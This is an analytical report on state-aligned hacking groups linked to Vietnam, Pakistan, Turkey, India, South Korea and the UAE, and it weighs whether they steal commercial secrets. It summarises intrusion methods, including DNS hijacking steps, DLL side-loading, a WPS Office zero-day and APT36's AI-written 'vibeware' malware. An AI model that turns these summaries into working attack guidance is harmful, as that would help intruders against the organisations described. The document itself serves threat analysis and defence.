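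Public reporting on APT32 fell sharply after 2020, so two detailed cases can look like a trend when there is little else to compare them with. A lack of reporting also isn't good evidence that the group is inactive. ESET's report on April to September 2026 has no chapter on APT32, but the firm says the report covers only a subset of what it gives paying customers.

Even so, leverage and domestic control explain more of the known corporate victims than catch-up does. The case for catch-up depends heavily on the carmakers, and would be much weaker if BMW's records showed that the hackers wanted something else. But the government may have had more than one purpose. Tim Wellsmore, who directed FireEye's threat intelligence in Asia, called state hacking "a low-cost, high-return model" because it takes fewer resources than running human spies. A government can also use the same hacking team for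 the police one month and for an industry ministry the next.

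## Groups linked to Pakistan and Turkey

Neither Pakistan nor Turkey has a clear known case of hackers stealing business secrets to help companies at home. Their known records also show no obvious beneficiary, whereas Vietnam had at least one carmaker that could have used BMW's files. Pakistan's groups mostly spy on India's government and armed forces, while Turkey's best-known group mostly targets foreign governments and Kurdish organisations. Both countries' groups also break into private companies. The Turkish group does so routinely, because a phone operator or an IT firm can lead it to the people it wants to spy on.

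### Transparent Tribe and SideCopy

Most reporting on Pakistan concerns two groups, Transparent Tribe (also called APT36) and SideCopy, which may not be separate organisations. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) describes a single Pakistan-based cluster, Storm-0156, that overlaps with both. Lumen, a US telecom company whose researchers worked with Microsoft on the case, describes the same overlap. Adding up reports under all three names would probably count some intrusions more than once.

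Lumen calls Storm-0156 a nation-state actor that mainly targets governments in the region, especially those of India and Afghanistan. Its targets also include technology organisations and the control systems of power companies. Knowing where the hackers work helps identify the state behind them, because Pakistan is not the only country with reasons to want Indian military files.

There is fairly good evidence that the group operates from Pakistan. On 4 May 2023, someone using an internet address in Pakistan logged in by remote desktop to one of the group's known command servers and stayed connected for about four and a half hours, from late morning to mid-afternoon Pakistani time. The address was dynamic, meaning that an internet provider assigns it to a customer temporarily. A hacker elsewhere could have relayed the connection through Pakistan, but Lumen then found several other dynamic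 addresses there with signs of belonging to the same operators, which makes a relay less likely.

Lumen also found signs that the group had help from people near its targets. In January 2023 it found a server set up to control Hak5 equipment, small hacking devices made for security testers. Someone has to plug one of these devices into a computer or a network cable, or bring a rogue Wi-Fi device close to the office, but the attack needs no phishing email or software flaw. The device can then copy data or run commands without most security software detecting it.

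Storm-0156 administered this server from its own machines. Between December 2022 and March 2023, the server exchanged a lot of data with an office of India's foreign ministry in Europe, an Indian national defence organisation and several other government bodies. A summary of Lumen's work for the security conference LABScon attributes the activity to a "close access team" and places the affected networks on two continents. Lumen inferred that the devices existed from the server and its traffic, and doesn't report recovering one from an office.

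If the inference is right, the state is very likely involved, since few criminals would risk planting hardware in a diplomatic office to read its papers. The hackers could still be officials or contractors. Neither Microsoft nor Lumen identifies a Pakistani agency, a company or a payment, so "aligned with" the state is the safest description here too.

### Malware written with AI

In March 2026 the security firm Bitdefender reported that APT36 had begun writing much of its malware with AI. Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues call this malware "vibeware" in *APT36*. The name comes from "vibe coding", which means letting an AI model write a program from plain instructions and accepting the code with little checking.

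The intrusions probably began with an email. Some victims received an archive containing a Windows shortcut file. Others received a PDF that displayed a résumé under a large "Download Document" button. The button took them to the hackers' website and probably downloaded a similar archive. Many scanners did not flag the PDF because the malicious files were elsewhere. Opening the shortcut ran PowerShell scripts in the computer's memory, and these fetched the main backdoor.

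From then on, the hackers worked by hand. They mapped the network, listed running programs, took screenshots, recorded audio and brought in more tools. They gathered sensitive files in one place and uploaded them to cloud storage.

The hackers sent instructions to their malware through ordinary office services, as APT32 did with Notion and Zulip. A backdoor called SheetCreep checked a Google spreadsheet for new entries, decrypted each one, ran it as a command and wrote the encrypted result back into the sheet. Other backdoors used Slack or Discord.

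Schipor and colleagues found backdoors, file stealers, a browser password stealer and several loaders (programs that start other malware). The hackers used a mixture of programming languages, including little-used ones such as Nim, Zig and Crystal, and produced new variants daily. Traces of AI code editors in the project files are strong evidence that AI wrote the programs. The programs were also full of emoji, which alone would be weak evidence.

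The attribution to APT36 is less certain, and Schipor and colleagues give it only medium confidence. They base it partly on the hackers' use of Cobalt Strike, Havoc and Gate Sentinel, but many other hackers can get these tools. A better clue is a loader called warcode.exe, which had appeared in older campaigns. Some samples also contained the username "kumar", a common Hindu name, which Schipor and colleagues think the hackers planted to mislead investigators. That is plausible, since the main victims are Indian officials. But a Pakistani name would presumably also have counted as evidence for Pakistan, so the username is better left out of the argument.

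#### How good was it?

Much of the code was poor. One program designed to steal browser passwords could never send them anywhere because its developers had left a template placeholder in place of their server's address. In the CrystalShell backdoor, checking whether an infected computer was still active also reset its last-seen time, so every computer always appeared online.

The developers also seem to have wanted one infected machine to keep a list of all the others, but they never gave the machines a way to share their status, so the list stayed empty. APT32's SPECTRALVIPER has a working feature of roughly this kind, in which one machine relays orders to the rest. This suggests that APT32's programmers are more skilled, or at least that they test their work more.

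AI did give the hackers some advantages. Security products recognise malware partly by how programs in common languages behave, and they have encountered much less malware written in Nim or Crystal. A developer who doesn't know these less common languages can now ask an AI model to translate a working program into one. ZigShell, for instance, appears to be CrystalShell rewritten in Zig, with Slack in place of Discord and better file transfers.

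Because the malware was easy to produce, the group could also install more of it. Most of the identified victims had several backdoors at once, written in different programming languages and contacting the hackers in different ways. A defender who found one and stopped looking would have left the others running. The hackers also kept Cobalt Strike and Havoc as a fallback, which suggests that they didn't fully trust the new tools.

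Schipor and colleagues call the change a "technical regression". That is right about the individual programs, but less clearly right about the group as a whole, because a mediocre backdoor can still be worthwhile if it costs almost nothing and runs alongside five others. Bitdefender concludes that modern behaviour-based security defeats such malware, but it has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells that kind of security. Even so, it warns in the same report that mediocre code can succeed by overwhelming defenders.

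These flaws may not recur in later campaigns. Most of the samples with known dates are from October 2025 to February 2026, and AI coding tools have improved since. Basic testing would also catch mistakes of this kind. Even with AI, the attackers in this campaign still relied on deceptive emails to get in and on people to run the intrusion. The operators were not especially careful and often mistyped their commands.

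### The Russian takeover

Microsoft and Lumen reported in December 2024 that a Russian group called Secret Blizzard, or Turla, had spent about two years inside the servers of Storm-0156, spying on the Pakistani group while it spied on India and Afghanistan. The US government attributes Secret Blizzard to Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service.

Microsoft dates the first activity to November 2022 and Lumen to December. Neither knows how the Russians first got in. They eventually entered 33 of the group's command servers, and by spring 2023 they had also reached the Pakistani operators' workstations. Lumen worked out the workstation access partly from the session of 4 May, when the Pakistani address was logged in to the group's server and was also in contact with a server the Russians used to control infected machines.

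The Russians used this access differently in the two countries. In Afghanistan they used the Pakistani backdoors to deliver their own to the foreign ministry, the intelligence directorate and Afghan consulates. In India they mostly stayed on Storm-0156's servers, some of which held files from Indian military and defence-related institutions. Microsoft saw only one case in which they used a Pakistani backdoor to infect an Indian desktop. This restraint may have been political, though Microsoft adds that it may have missed other cases.

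The takeover suggests that Storm-0156 protected itself badly, but the initial break-in is not the best evidence of this, because Secret Blizzard is one of Russia's most capable groups. By Microsoft's count, it had used the tools or servers of at least six other groups in seven years. Lumen traces the practice to 2019, when researchers first saw Secret Blizzard using an Iranian group's servers. Hackers are also hard to protect, because security software on their machines may report their unreleased tools to the software's maker and they routinely delete the logs that would help them notice an intruder.

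The Russians controlled their malware from some of the same servers for months, and one Pakistani server stayed in contact with them, on and off, from December 2022 to October 2024. A careful team would probably have noticed the connection or at least replaced the server. The Pakistani workstations also held passwords for the group's servers and its victims' networks, so the Russians may have collected those too.

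A modest attacker can therefore unintentionally pass a victim's files to a much more capable one. A company might reasonably tolerate Pakistan having a particular document but still be alarmed to learn that Russia had a copy. Microsoft similarly warns that organisations compromised by one group may be compromised by another through the same opening.

### What Pakistan's hackers were looking for

The AI-written tools contain lists of files to collect, which are unusually direct evidence of what the hackers wanted. LuminousStealer searched every drive for text files, PDFs, images, compressed archives and Microsoft Office documents. BackupSpy, which also watched for external drives, had a similar list that left out archives and added web pages and some data formats. Neither list included engineering drawings or program source code. Engineering plans could still have been in a PDF or an archive,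 but hackers looking mainly for designs would probably have added the usual drawing formats.

BackupSpy also skipped files over 50 megabytes, which would exclude a large AI model's weights. The operators could change this limit by editing a settings file, so it indicates what they expected to find and doesn't mean they were unable to take larger files.

Schipor and colleagues conclude from the material they recovered that the hackers wanted army personnel records, diplomatic papers, and documents on strategy and defence. The main victims were people associated with the Indian government and its embassies. A recovered screenshot showed a LinkedIn list of employees at a government agency connected with the military, which the hackers could have used to choose whom to approach. The secondary targets included "several private businesses", but the report doesn't name them or describe their work.

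Other researchers have reported phishing by Transparent Tribe aimed at students in Indian universities and at India's state-owned defence manufacturers. The phishing of manufacturers is more likely to be economic espionage. Pakistan also makes and exports weapons, including the JF-17 fighter it builds with China, so an Indian company's designs or export prices could be useful to Pakistani industry. But Pakistan's armed forces would have an even more obvious use for the same files, since they might one day face those weapons.

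That military use would fall outside the usual definition of economic espionage, and nothing in these accounts links a stolen Indian design to a Pakistani manufacturer. The motive for targeting the power companies that Lumen mentions is also ambiguous, because a hostile state may want access to a power grid for sabotage or military planning. Pakistan's hackers have stolen secrets from the Indian state for years, but there is little evidence that they sought industrial secrets.

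### Sea Turtle and the internet's address book

Turkey's best-documented group is Sea Turtle, which Microsoft calls Marbled Dust and PwC calls Teal Kurma. It became known for an attack that could work even if the victim's own computers were secure. In April 2019, Adamitis, Maynor and colleagues at Cisco Talos, the network equipment maker's security arm, described how the group had compromised at least 40 organisations in 13 countries since about January 2017.

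The attack exploits the DNS lookups that computers make to find websites. An organisation usually manages its DNS entries, which hold the addresses of its machines, through a registrar, the company that sold it the name. Above the registrars are registries, each of which runs a whole ending such as .com or .gr. Anyone who can change an entry can decide which machine a visitor reaches:

1. The hackers gained control of the target's DNS entries, for example by stealing an administrator's password or by breaking into the registrar or the registry.
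2. They changed the entries, so that someone looking up a ministry's webmail, say, received the address of the hackers' server.
3. The server showed a copy of the login page, recorded the password, and then passed the user on to the real service.
4. The hackers later used the password to log in as that person.

A change could last from a few minutes to a few days, and the user noticed at most a short delay. Browsers try to prevent this kind of deception by checking a site's certificate, a digital document that confirms its identity, and showing a padlock. But issuers of basic certificates generally check only that the applicant controls the site's domain name, and the hackers controlled it while the change was in place. They could therefore get a genuine certificate for someone else's site, and the browser showed the padlock as usual.

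Once inside a network, the hackers stole the organisation's real certificates and used them to imitate its remote-access login and collect more passwords. Because they then logged in with valid passwords, they left very little evidence for defenders to find.

Adamitis and colleagues divide the victims into two groups. The primary victims were foreign ministries, military organisations, intelligence agencies and prominent energy organisations, nearly all in the Middle East and North Africa. The secondary victims were registrars, telecom companies, internet providers, IT firms and one registry, and the hackers probably broke into them to reach the first group.

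One secondary victim was Netnod, a Swedish non-profit that helps run the internet's infrastructure. The hackers used their access there to collect the passwords of administrators who manage Saudi Arabia's .sa domain names. In March 2019 they targeted Cafax, a small Swedish consulting firm with a consultant who helped manage a part of the DNS that Netnod ran. Adamitis and colleagues have high confidence that the hackers were trying to get back into Netnod.

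The attacks took planning and a good understanding of who trusts whom on the internet, but no known zero-day. The seven software flaws on the researchers' list were already public, and one dated from 2009. Exposure did not easily deter the hackers. They kept their access to the organisation that runs Greece's .gr domain for at least five days after it acknowledged a break-in on 19 April 2019, according to SecurityWeek. Cisco Talos' *Sea Turtle keeps on swimming* reports that someone using one of the hackers' servers had searched for the Talos blog and the website of Britain's cyber security agency, presumably to read about the group's own attacks.

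An organisation can make this much harder by using a registry lock, which blocks changes to its DNS entries until someone confirms them through a separate channel. Firewalls and antivirus software would have done little to stop the hackers, because they could collect passwords before they touched the organisation's network.

### The link to Turkey

Adamitis and colleagues had high confidence that a state was behind the campaign but did not name one. Reuters made the link to Turkey public in January 2020, in *Hackers acting in Turkey’s interests believed to be behind recent cyberattacks*. Two British officials and one American official told Reuters that the attacks looked like state-backed spying to advance Turkish interests.

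They based this conclusion on the victims, which included governments that matter to Turkey, on similarities to earlier attacks that had used infrastructure registered from Turkey, and on confidential intelligence that they would not describe. Reuters independently checked public DNS records and found at least 30 targeted organisations, including the Cypriot and Greek government email services, Iraq's national security adviser and Albania's state intelligence service. One private investigator said that the Albanian service had lost hundreds of usernames and passwords.

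These accusers were government officials, unlike most of APT32's, so their agreement carries some weight. But they spoke anonymously, the British and American agencies that Reuters approached did not publicly name a culprit, and outsiders can't check the secret part of the evidence. The officials also said they didn't know which people or organisations were responsible. Turkey's interior ministry declined to comment.

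Later research also suggests a link to Turkey. PwC's *The Tortoise and The Malwahare* (2023) found that the group had set up web addresses imitating a Kurdish news agency, an Arab human rights organisation in the Golan Heights and a US-funded Arabic television channel. The imitation of the Kurdish agency is the strongest evidence of the three, since the Turkish state has fought the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) for decades and few other governments would want to target readers of Kurdish news. There is good evidence that the group is aligned with Turkey, but no proof that the Turkish state runs it.

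### Dutch telecom and IT firms

On 5 January 2024 the Dutch security firm Hunt & Hackett reported that Sea Turtle had been attacking organisations in the Netherlands. The targets included Kurdish websites, but also telecom companies, media organisations, internet providers and IT firms. Someone who knew only the victims' industries could easily mistake the attacks for economic espionage.

The Hacker News' *Sea Turtle Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2024) quotes a different explanation of the targets from Hunt & Hackett, which said the hackers used service providers to get personal information on minority groups and possible dissidents. PwC describes the same reasoning. A telecom company holds call logs and records of which websites its customers visit, while an IT firm may have access to its clients' networks.

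In a fairly simple intrusion in early 2023, the hackers used a VPN to log in to an organisation's account on cPanel, a control panel for managing hosted websites, and installed a program on the server, according to *Sea Turtle group targets cPanel with reverse shell*, an advisory from the Singaporean government agency IMDA. The program, which PwC calls SnappyTCP, is a reverse shell, which makes the infected server contact the hackers and then accept their commands. Companies often restrict incoming connections more tightly than outgoing ones, so this is an easy way past a firewall.

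In one case the hackers stole the entire email archive of an organisation with close ties to Kurdish political groups, a Hunt & Hackett researcher said in Dark Reading's *Turkish APT 'Sea Turtle' Resurfaces to Spy on Kurdish Opposition* (2024). The hackers put such archives in a public folder of a website, from which they could then download them, according to MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues hackers' methods. Anyone else who guessed the address could presumably have downloaded them too.

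The researcher didn't know how the hackers had obtained the cPanel password, but suggested that they might have guessed it or found it in an old leak. The hackers overwrote system logs to hide their activity, yet kept many of their tools in a public GitHub account. PwC found that SnappyTCP was almost identical to code in a public account, and thought there was a realistic chance that the hackers controlled that account.

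Hunt & Hackett rated the group "moderate in sophistication", according to The Record's *Turkish ‘Sea Turtle’ hackers target Dutch companies in espionage campaign*. Adamitis and colleagues had called the same hackers highly capable. The two assessments are compatible, because the earlier campaign was clever mainly in its choice of targets, and a simple tool on a registrar's server can do more damage than an excellent one on an ordinary desktop.

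### The Output Messenger zero-day

Microsoft described a more technically ambitious operation in May 2025. From April 2024, Marbled Dust had used a zero-day vulnerability in Output Messenger, a chat program for organisations, to spy on targets in Iraq. Microsoft has high confidence that the targets were associated with the Kurdish military (*Marbled Dust leverages zero-day in Output Messenger for regional espionage*, 2025).

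The hackers first needed a valid login. Microsoft doesn't know how they got one in each case, but suspects that they hijacked DNS entries or registered misspelled web addresses to catch passwords, as they had before. They then exploited a flaw in how the chat server stores files. Users can upload files to a shared folder, but the software didn't properly check the file names, so the hackers could place a file elsewhere on the server by putting a series of "go up one folder" instructions in its name.

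The hackers chose the folder of programs that Windows runs at startup. Their script then launched a backdoor with the same name as a genuine part of Output Messenger. From the server, they could read every user's messages, steal data and impersonate users. Some users' computers received a second backdoor, in an installer with the real chat program. On at least one victim's machine, the hackers packed files into an archive on the desktop, probably to send to their own server.

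Microsoft regards the zero-day as a sign of a notable rise in the group's ability. The group's earlier campaigns had relied on public flaws, which supports that view, but the rise may be modest. Failing to check file names is a long-understood mistake, and Output Messenger is a specialised program. Only someone who could already log in could exploit the flaw. Microsoft doesn't establish whether the hackers discovered the flaw or bought it.

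Microsoft has moderate confidence that Marbled Dust first finds out whether a target uses Output Messenger and then decides whether to attack through it. Like APT32 with Chinese office-management software, the group seems willing to study an obscure product because its targets use it.

StrongPity, another group that researchers connect with Turkey, hides spyware in working installers for popular free programs. The suspected Turkish link is based largely on the group's targets, who have included Kurds in Turkey and Syria, so the attribution is weaker than the one for Sea Turtle. StrongPity's known purpose is spying on people, not stealing companies' designs.

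### Persistence, access and commercial secrets

The two countries' hackers make up for ordinary tools in different ways. Pakistan's groups do it through persistence. They have revised the CrimsonRAT backdoor over several years, they install several programs on the same victim's systems, and some of their infections last for months. Better email filtering, prompt updates and software that detects unusual behaviour should stop much of this, but wouldn't prevent someone from plugging in a device.

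Sea Turtle, Turkey's main group, looks for targets such as registrars, internet providers and chat servers, where a simple tool can give it a great deal of access. A company can't fully protect itself against this alone, because the weak point may be a supplier it has never considered part of its security. For a well-defended technology company, the Turkish approach is probably more worrying than the Pakistani one, even though Sea Turtle has shown little interest in such companies as targets in themselves.

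The energy organisations targeted in the 2019 campaign are the most likely victims of commercial theft in the Turkish record. Turkey was then in a dispute with Cyprus and Greece over gas in the eastern Mediterranean, and its state oil company drilled in waters that Cyprus claims. Stolen survey data or contract terms could have helped that company, which would be economic espionage, but they could equally have helped Turkish diplomats. Adamitis and colleagues don't identify the energy organisations or what the hackers took from them, so commercial theft is only a possibility.

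PwC allows for a commercial motive too, saying that the group almost certainly collects information to further "some type of economic or political interest", but it emphasizes spying and surveillance. The Hunt & Hackett researcher was more definite, telling Dark Reading that Turkish groups are mainly known for political espionage and locating dissidents.

Some commercial thefts may have gone unnoticed. The same researcher said that Turkish hacking gets less press than its scale would suggest. The researcher's firm tracked ten groups operating in Turkey, including some with no link to the state and a couple on the Kurdish side. The private businesses in the APT36 campaign are unidentified. If one of them was a manufacturer whose prices or drawings had reached a Pakistani competitor, the conclusion about Pakistan would have to change.

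## Groups linked to India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates

Researchers connect India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which rarely appear on lists of states that hack companies, with groups that have targeted companies or business executives. The groups connected with South Korea and the UAE have used zero-days. The accounts of these groups don't trace any stolen design to a competitor in the three countries. Most of the companies known to have been targeted make weapons, so the hackers' purpose is unusually hard to judge.

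### A Turkish missile maker

In July 2025 hackers sent a Turkish maker of precision-guided missiles an invitation to a real conference on unmanned vehicles, which was due to open in Istanbul on 28 July. Arctic Wolf's *Dropping Elephant APT Group Targets Turkish Defense Industry* attributes the campaign to Patchwork, also called Dropping Elephant, a group the security firm suspects is Indian.

The invitation was a Windows shortcut file. Opening it ran PowerShell commands that downloaded five files from a website the hackers had registered in late June:

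- a PDF copied from the conference's own website, for the victim to read
- a genuine copy of VLC, a popular video player
- a malicious DLL with a name that VLC expects
- a genuine Microsoft program for scheduling tasks
- the backdoor, encrypted and named to look like a VLC log

The scheduling program started VLC at regular intervals, and VLC loaded the DLL, which decrypted and ran the backdoor. APT32 used the same side-loading technique in Cobalt Kitty.

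The backdoor could run commands, upload files and take screenshots. Arctic Wolf notes that when a victim works on files kept on a remote server, screenshots let the hackers copy a diagram from the screen without breaking into the server. The backdoor's command server displayed an imitation of the website of Pardus, a version of Linux developed with Turkish government support, which an analyst at a Turkish arms company might well have mistaken for the real site.

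Arctic Wolf compared the backdoor with Patchwork malware from November 2024, which helps connect the attack to the group but not to the Indian state. The server's location doesn't help connect the attack to the Indian state either, since its address belonged to American and British hosting companies and its name record pointed to an Iranian reseller. The Hacker News' *Spear-Phishing Using Malicious LNK Files* (2025) calls Patchwork state-sponsored, which is firmer than Arctic Wolf's wording. Arctic Wolf doesn't report that the hackers stole anything.

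### Military secret or industrial property?

The files could have served either industry or the armed forces, as with the Pakistani phishing of Indian arms makers. India makes and exports missiles, so its industry could learn from a Turkish guidance system or a list of supplier prices. Turkey also cooperates militarily with Pakistan, which India had fought in May 2025, so India's armed forces had their own reason to want the files. The theft would clearly be economic espionage only if it was meant to help Indian manufacturers.

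Arctic Wolf favours a geopolitical explanation because the campaign coincided with closer Turkish-Pakistani cooperation and with tension between India and Pakistan. The overlap with the fighting between India and Pakistan is weaker evidence than it seems, because India-linked hackers were probably interested in Turkish arms already. *TA397 Delivers Espionage RATs wmRAT and MiyaRAT in the Turkish Defense Sector* (Apostol, 2024) reports that Bitter, another group linked to India, sent phishing emails to an organisation in the Turkish defence sector on 18 November 2024, about six months before the fighting. Turkey's ties with Pakistan could explain this earlier interest, but so could Turkey's success as an arms exporter.

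The stolen files would be better evidence of whether the hackers had a military or an industrial motive. An air-defence officer wants to know a missile's range, how it finds its target and what will jam it. A rival manufacturer also needs production drawings, material specifications and the results of failed tests. If the hackers had copied the production drawings and ignored the performance data, the industrial explanation would be much stronger. But the published account lists no stolen files, and the backdoor's general-purpose commands don't show what the hackers meant to collect.

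Military intelligence still seems the more likely purpose, mainly because the groups linked to India have mostly spied on governments and armed forces. Confidence in this should be modest, because Arctic Wolf lists finance, energy, aviation and pharmaceuticals among Patchwork's most targeted sectors and says the group seeks sensitive business information as well as military information.

The missile maker would have to stop the same shortcut file and the same backdoor whether the purpose was commercial or military, but the purpose affects the damage that follows. A competitor with the drawings might take sales from the company over many years. A purely military theft can also be a commercial disaster, because if a foreign air force learned how to jam the missile, the company might have to redesign it and warn its existing customers.

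The hackers' purpose matters more to other companies trying to judge whether they could be targeted next. Hackers who collect intelligence on Pakistan's suppliers have little reason to attack a carmaker, while hackers working for domestic industry might. But a government that stole a design for its air force can still give it to a manufacturer years later, so the original purpose doesn't permanently limit how the design is used.

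### Bitter and SideWinder

Bitter's link to India is the best-supported state link among these groups. *The Bitter End*, a study by Proofpoint and the security firm Threatray, concludes that Bitter very likely works for an Indian intelligence organisation.

Researchers collected 122 internet domains that Bitter had used over several years and checked when each was registered, first appeared in DNS records, and received a security certificate. Most of these events fell within office hours in India, as did most of the commands that Bitter's operators typed by hand. The timing alone is weak evidence for India over Pakistan, whose clocks are only half an hour behind. But Bitter had also sent phishing emails from hacked Pakistani government accounts, and its targets often had dealings with Pakistan or China. It also shared a backdoor with two other groups that researchers consider Indian, though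 this evidence depends on those attributions being right.

An intrusion by Bitter on 5 December 2024 shows in unusual detail how the group works. Its malware had been contacting its server every 19 minutes for 18 hours, each time sending the computer's name and the user's name. At 10:57 am Indian time, an operator replied and asked for a description of the machine. In the next exchange, the operator tried to install a backdoor but requested a file that wasn't on the server. About three hours later, the operator tried again, this time from a shared folder on a second server.

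In that folder, Proofpoint found more of the group's malware, along with a Bangladeshi tax document and a strategic paper from a Bangladeshi military organisation, both very likely stolen by the hackers. Neither document is a trade secret. Two documents are a tiny sample, but they are direct evidence of what Bitter collects.

Bitter is active but not especially skilled. *The Bitter End* (Elshinbary, Attfield and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the study, reports that Proofpoint has not seen the group use a zero-day since the company began tracking it in 2021. Most of the group's recent emails didn't even include a decoy document. It is more careful about backdoors, inspecting each computer before sending one, which keeps its better tools off unimportant machines.

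SideWinder has a stronger record of attacking private businesses, but its sponsor is less certain. Kaspersky (2025) reported that the group had turned toward nuclear power agencies in South Asia, as well as shipping and logistics companies. *SideWinder targets the maritime and nuclear sectors with an updated toolset* also lists telecom companies, consultancies, IT firms, estate agents and hotels among the targets. Most attacks still targeted ministries and diplomats.

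SideWinder sent Word documents that fetched a second file, which exploited a Microsoft Office flaw known since 2017. Some documents were about nuclear plants or port authorities, and another was an offer for a freelance developer to work on a video game called "Galactic Odyssey". Organisations that had installed their updates should have been safe from this flaw. When security products began to detect the group's malware, it often had a modified version ready in less than five hours. APT32 took longer to respond in Operation Cobalt Kitty, but it brought in entirely new backdoors rather than altering existing ones.

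Kaspersky says such an attack could expose a nuclear facility's operational data, research projects and staff records, but doesn't report that the hackers took any of these. Research files could help a domestic nuclear industry, but operational data and staff records would be more useful to an intelligence service. The purpose of the shipping attacks is also unclear. Many of them were in Djibouti, where China has a naval base, and port records can reveal the movements of warships and military cargo.

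Neither Kaspersky account names a state behind SideWinder. The entry *Unidentified 093 (Sidewinder)* in Malpedia, a malware catalogue, lists a 2022 Check Point report whose title calls the group "Suspected India-based". Dedola and Berdnikov include diplomatic entities in India among its targets, which counts somewhat against that view unless the victims were foreign embassies there.

Patchwork has kept developing its tools. SOC Prime's *Dropping Elephant APT* summarises research on the group's methods into 2026, including its use of surveillance software for Android phones. In a campaign with Chinese themes, Rapid7 found a version of the group's backdoor with better encryption and code that is harder to analyse.

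### APT-C-60 and DarkHotel

In early 2024 a group called APT-C-60 used a zero-day in WPS Office, a Chinese alternative to Microsoft Office with more than 500 million users. ESET's *Analysis of two arbitrary code execution vulnerabilities affecting WPS Office* explains how the attack worked:

1. The hackers made a spreadsheet and saved it in a web-page format. When the victim opened it, WPS Office automatically downloaded a malicious DLL.
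2. WPS Office stored the DLL under a name calculated from its web address, so the hackers knew in advance where it would be.
3. They covered the spreadsheet with a picture of ordinary rows and columns, and attached a hidden link to the picture.
4. A click on any apparent cell opened the link, which told part of WPS Office to load the DLL. The software checked neither the file's location nor who had made it.

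The missing check is a basic mistake, much like the one in Output Messenger, but exploiting it reliably took a good knowledge of WPS Office and Windows. WPS Office has far more users than the specialised programs that Sea Turtle and APT32 exploited, so a flaw in it exposes many more people to attack. ESET's *Spy group exploits WPS Office zero day* (2024) leaves open whether APT-C-60 developed the exploit or bought it.

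Kingsoft, which makes WPS Office, quietly fixed the flaw in March 2024. ESET then found that attackers could still misuse the same part of the program in another way. Kingsoft closed the second hole by the end of May but didn't want to publicise the attacks. Its customers had little reason to hurry with the update until security firms published their findings in August.

ESET calls APT-C-60 "South Korea-aligned" but gives no reasons in either account, and it doesn't identify any company among the victims. Kamei (2024), in *Attack Exploiting Legitimate Service by APT-C-60*, found decoy documents suggesting attacks in Japan, China and South Korea. This choice of victims can't support ESET's label without further explanation, though it doesn't refute it either, since a South Korean agency might spy on people at home, as APT32 does in Vietnam.

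Between June and August 2025, APT-C-60 posed as job seekers and emailed recruitment staff in Japan, according to *Update on Attacks by Threat Group APT-C-60* (2025) from JPCERT/CC, Japan's computer emergency response centre. Recruiters are hard to protect because their work involves opening files from strangers. The group kept attacking Japanese organisations in 2026, using emails that linked to an archive on Proton Drive, a legitimate storage service (JPCERT/CC, *Update on Attacks by Threat Group APT-C-60 in 2026*, 2026).

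DarkHotel, an older group that researchers often connect with South Korea, showed a much clearer interest in business. In 2014 Kaspersky described how the group attacked executives staying in luxury hotels. The hackers broke into a hotel's network, waited for a chosen guest to check in and connect to the Wi-Fi, infected the guest's computer, and then deleted their tools from the network. The targets were Americans and Asians doing business in the Asia-Pacific region, including chief executives, sales directors and senior research staff.

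The Darkhotel hackers targeted specific people. Kaspersky's *The Darkhotel APT* reports that its researchers took decoy computers to some of the hotels but attracted no attacks. Schneier's *Sophisticated Targeted Attack Via Hotel Networks* notes that the group's phishing emails also used zero-days in Flash, then a common browser add-on.

DarkHotel's choice of victims fits commercial theft better than anything known about Patchwork or Bitter, because the laptops of research and sales directors may hold designs and prices. It would also fit a government preparing to negotiate with foreign investors. South Korea has electronics, car and chemical companies that could use such secrets, but so do several of its neighbours. Even proof that the programmers spoke Korean wouldn't show whether they worked for the South or the North. DarkHotel is therefore only weak evidence of economic espionage by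 the South Korean government, though it is a good example of how to spy on businesspeople.

### Stealth Falcon

Stealth Falcon, which researchers connect with the UAE, used the most advanced technique in this group of cases. In March 2025 it tried to break into a Turkish defence company with a Windows zero-day, according to Check Point Research's *CVE-2025-33053, Stealth Falcon and Horus* (2025).

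The hackers disguised a shortcut as a PDF report on damage to a telescopic mast. The shortcut opened a genuine Windows diagnostic tool but set the tool's working folder to one on the hackers' server. The tool normally starts several small Windows programs, including one called route.exe, and it looks for them in the working folder first. It therefore ran the hackers' route.exe straight from the internet. Microsoft released a fix on 10 June 2025.

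The malicious program checked for 109 processes belonging to 17 makers of security software, and could stop if it found one the hackers wanted to avoid. It then installed a limited backdoor that mainly gave the hackers information about the computer, so they could decide whether to use more advanced tools on it. Those tools included a keylogger and a program that copied the password database from a company's domain controller.

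Check Point Research found one bug, which made the program try to close two processes named "i" and "e" instead of the ones it had used. The tools were otherwise well made and hard to analyse. Flaws in Windows are especially valuable because almost every company uses it. Check Point says the group has a history of "acquiring" zero-days, which may mean buying them. If so, a small, rich state could become a dangerous hacking power without training many researchers of its own.

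Someone associated with the defence company uploaded a file to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, which led to the discovery. Check Point describes an attempted attack and reports no stolen designs, so the hackers' purpose is uncertain, as it is in the missile maker's case. Their other known targets were mostly governments and defence organisations in the Middle East and Africa. In 2023, they sent a fake supplier application form to a high-profile organisation in Qatar.

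Check Point's *Inside Stealth Falcon’s Espionage Campaign Using a Microsoft Zero-Day* says that Stealth Falcon "likely" carried out the operation. It bases this attribution on similarities in code, servers, methods and targets, but doesn't name a sponsoring state. The Record describes the group as having longstanding ties to the UAE.

### Why friendly states are named less often

The researchers who found these attacks were often much surer about the group than about the state:

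| Group | Usual suspect | What the researchers wrote about the state | Reasons published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchwork | India | Suspected Indian origin (Arctic Wolf) | Mainly the choice of target |
| Bitter | India | Very likely works for Indian intelligence (Proofpoint) | Working hours, targets and shared tools |
| SideWinder | India | No state named (Dedola and Berdnikov) | None |
| APT-C-60 | South Korea | "South Korea-aligned" (ESET) | None |
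| Stealth Falcon | UAE | No state named (Check Point Research) | None |

Friendly relations with the United States probably explain some of this. South Korea is an American ally, the UAE hosts American forces, and Washington wants India's help against China. If American officials catch a friendly government hacking, they can complain in private and keep the relationship. A public accusation would do more damage to relations than one against China or Iran, with which relations are already bad. The British and American officials who connected Sea Turtle with Turkey, a NATO ally, spoke to Reuters only anonymously.

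Security firms have their own reasons to be cautious about accusing a country of hacking. Many sell to governments and large companies, and may have customers or staff in that country. Their Western clients also pay mainly to learn about threats to themselves, so a firm may see little benefit in publishing a long study of attacks on Bangladesh, for example.

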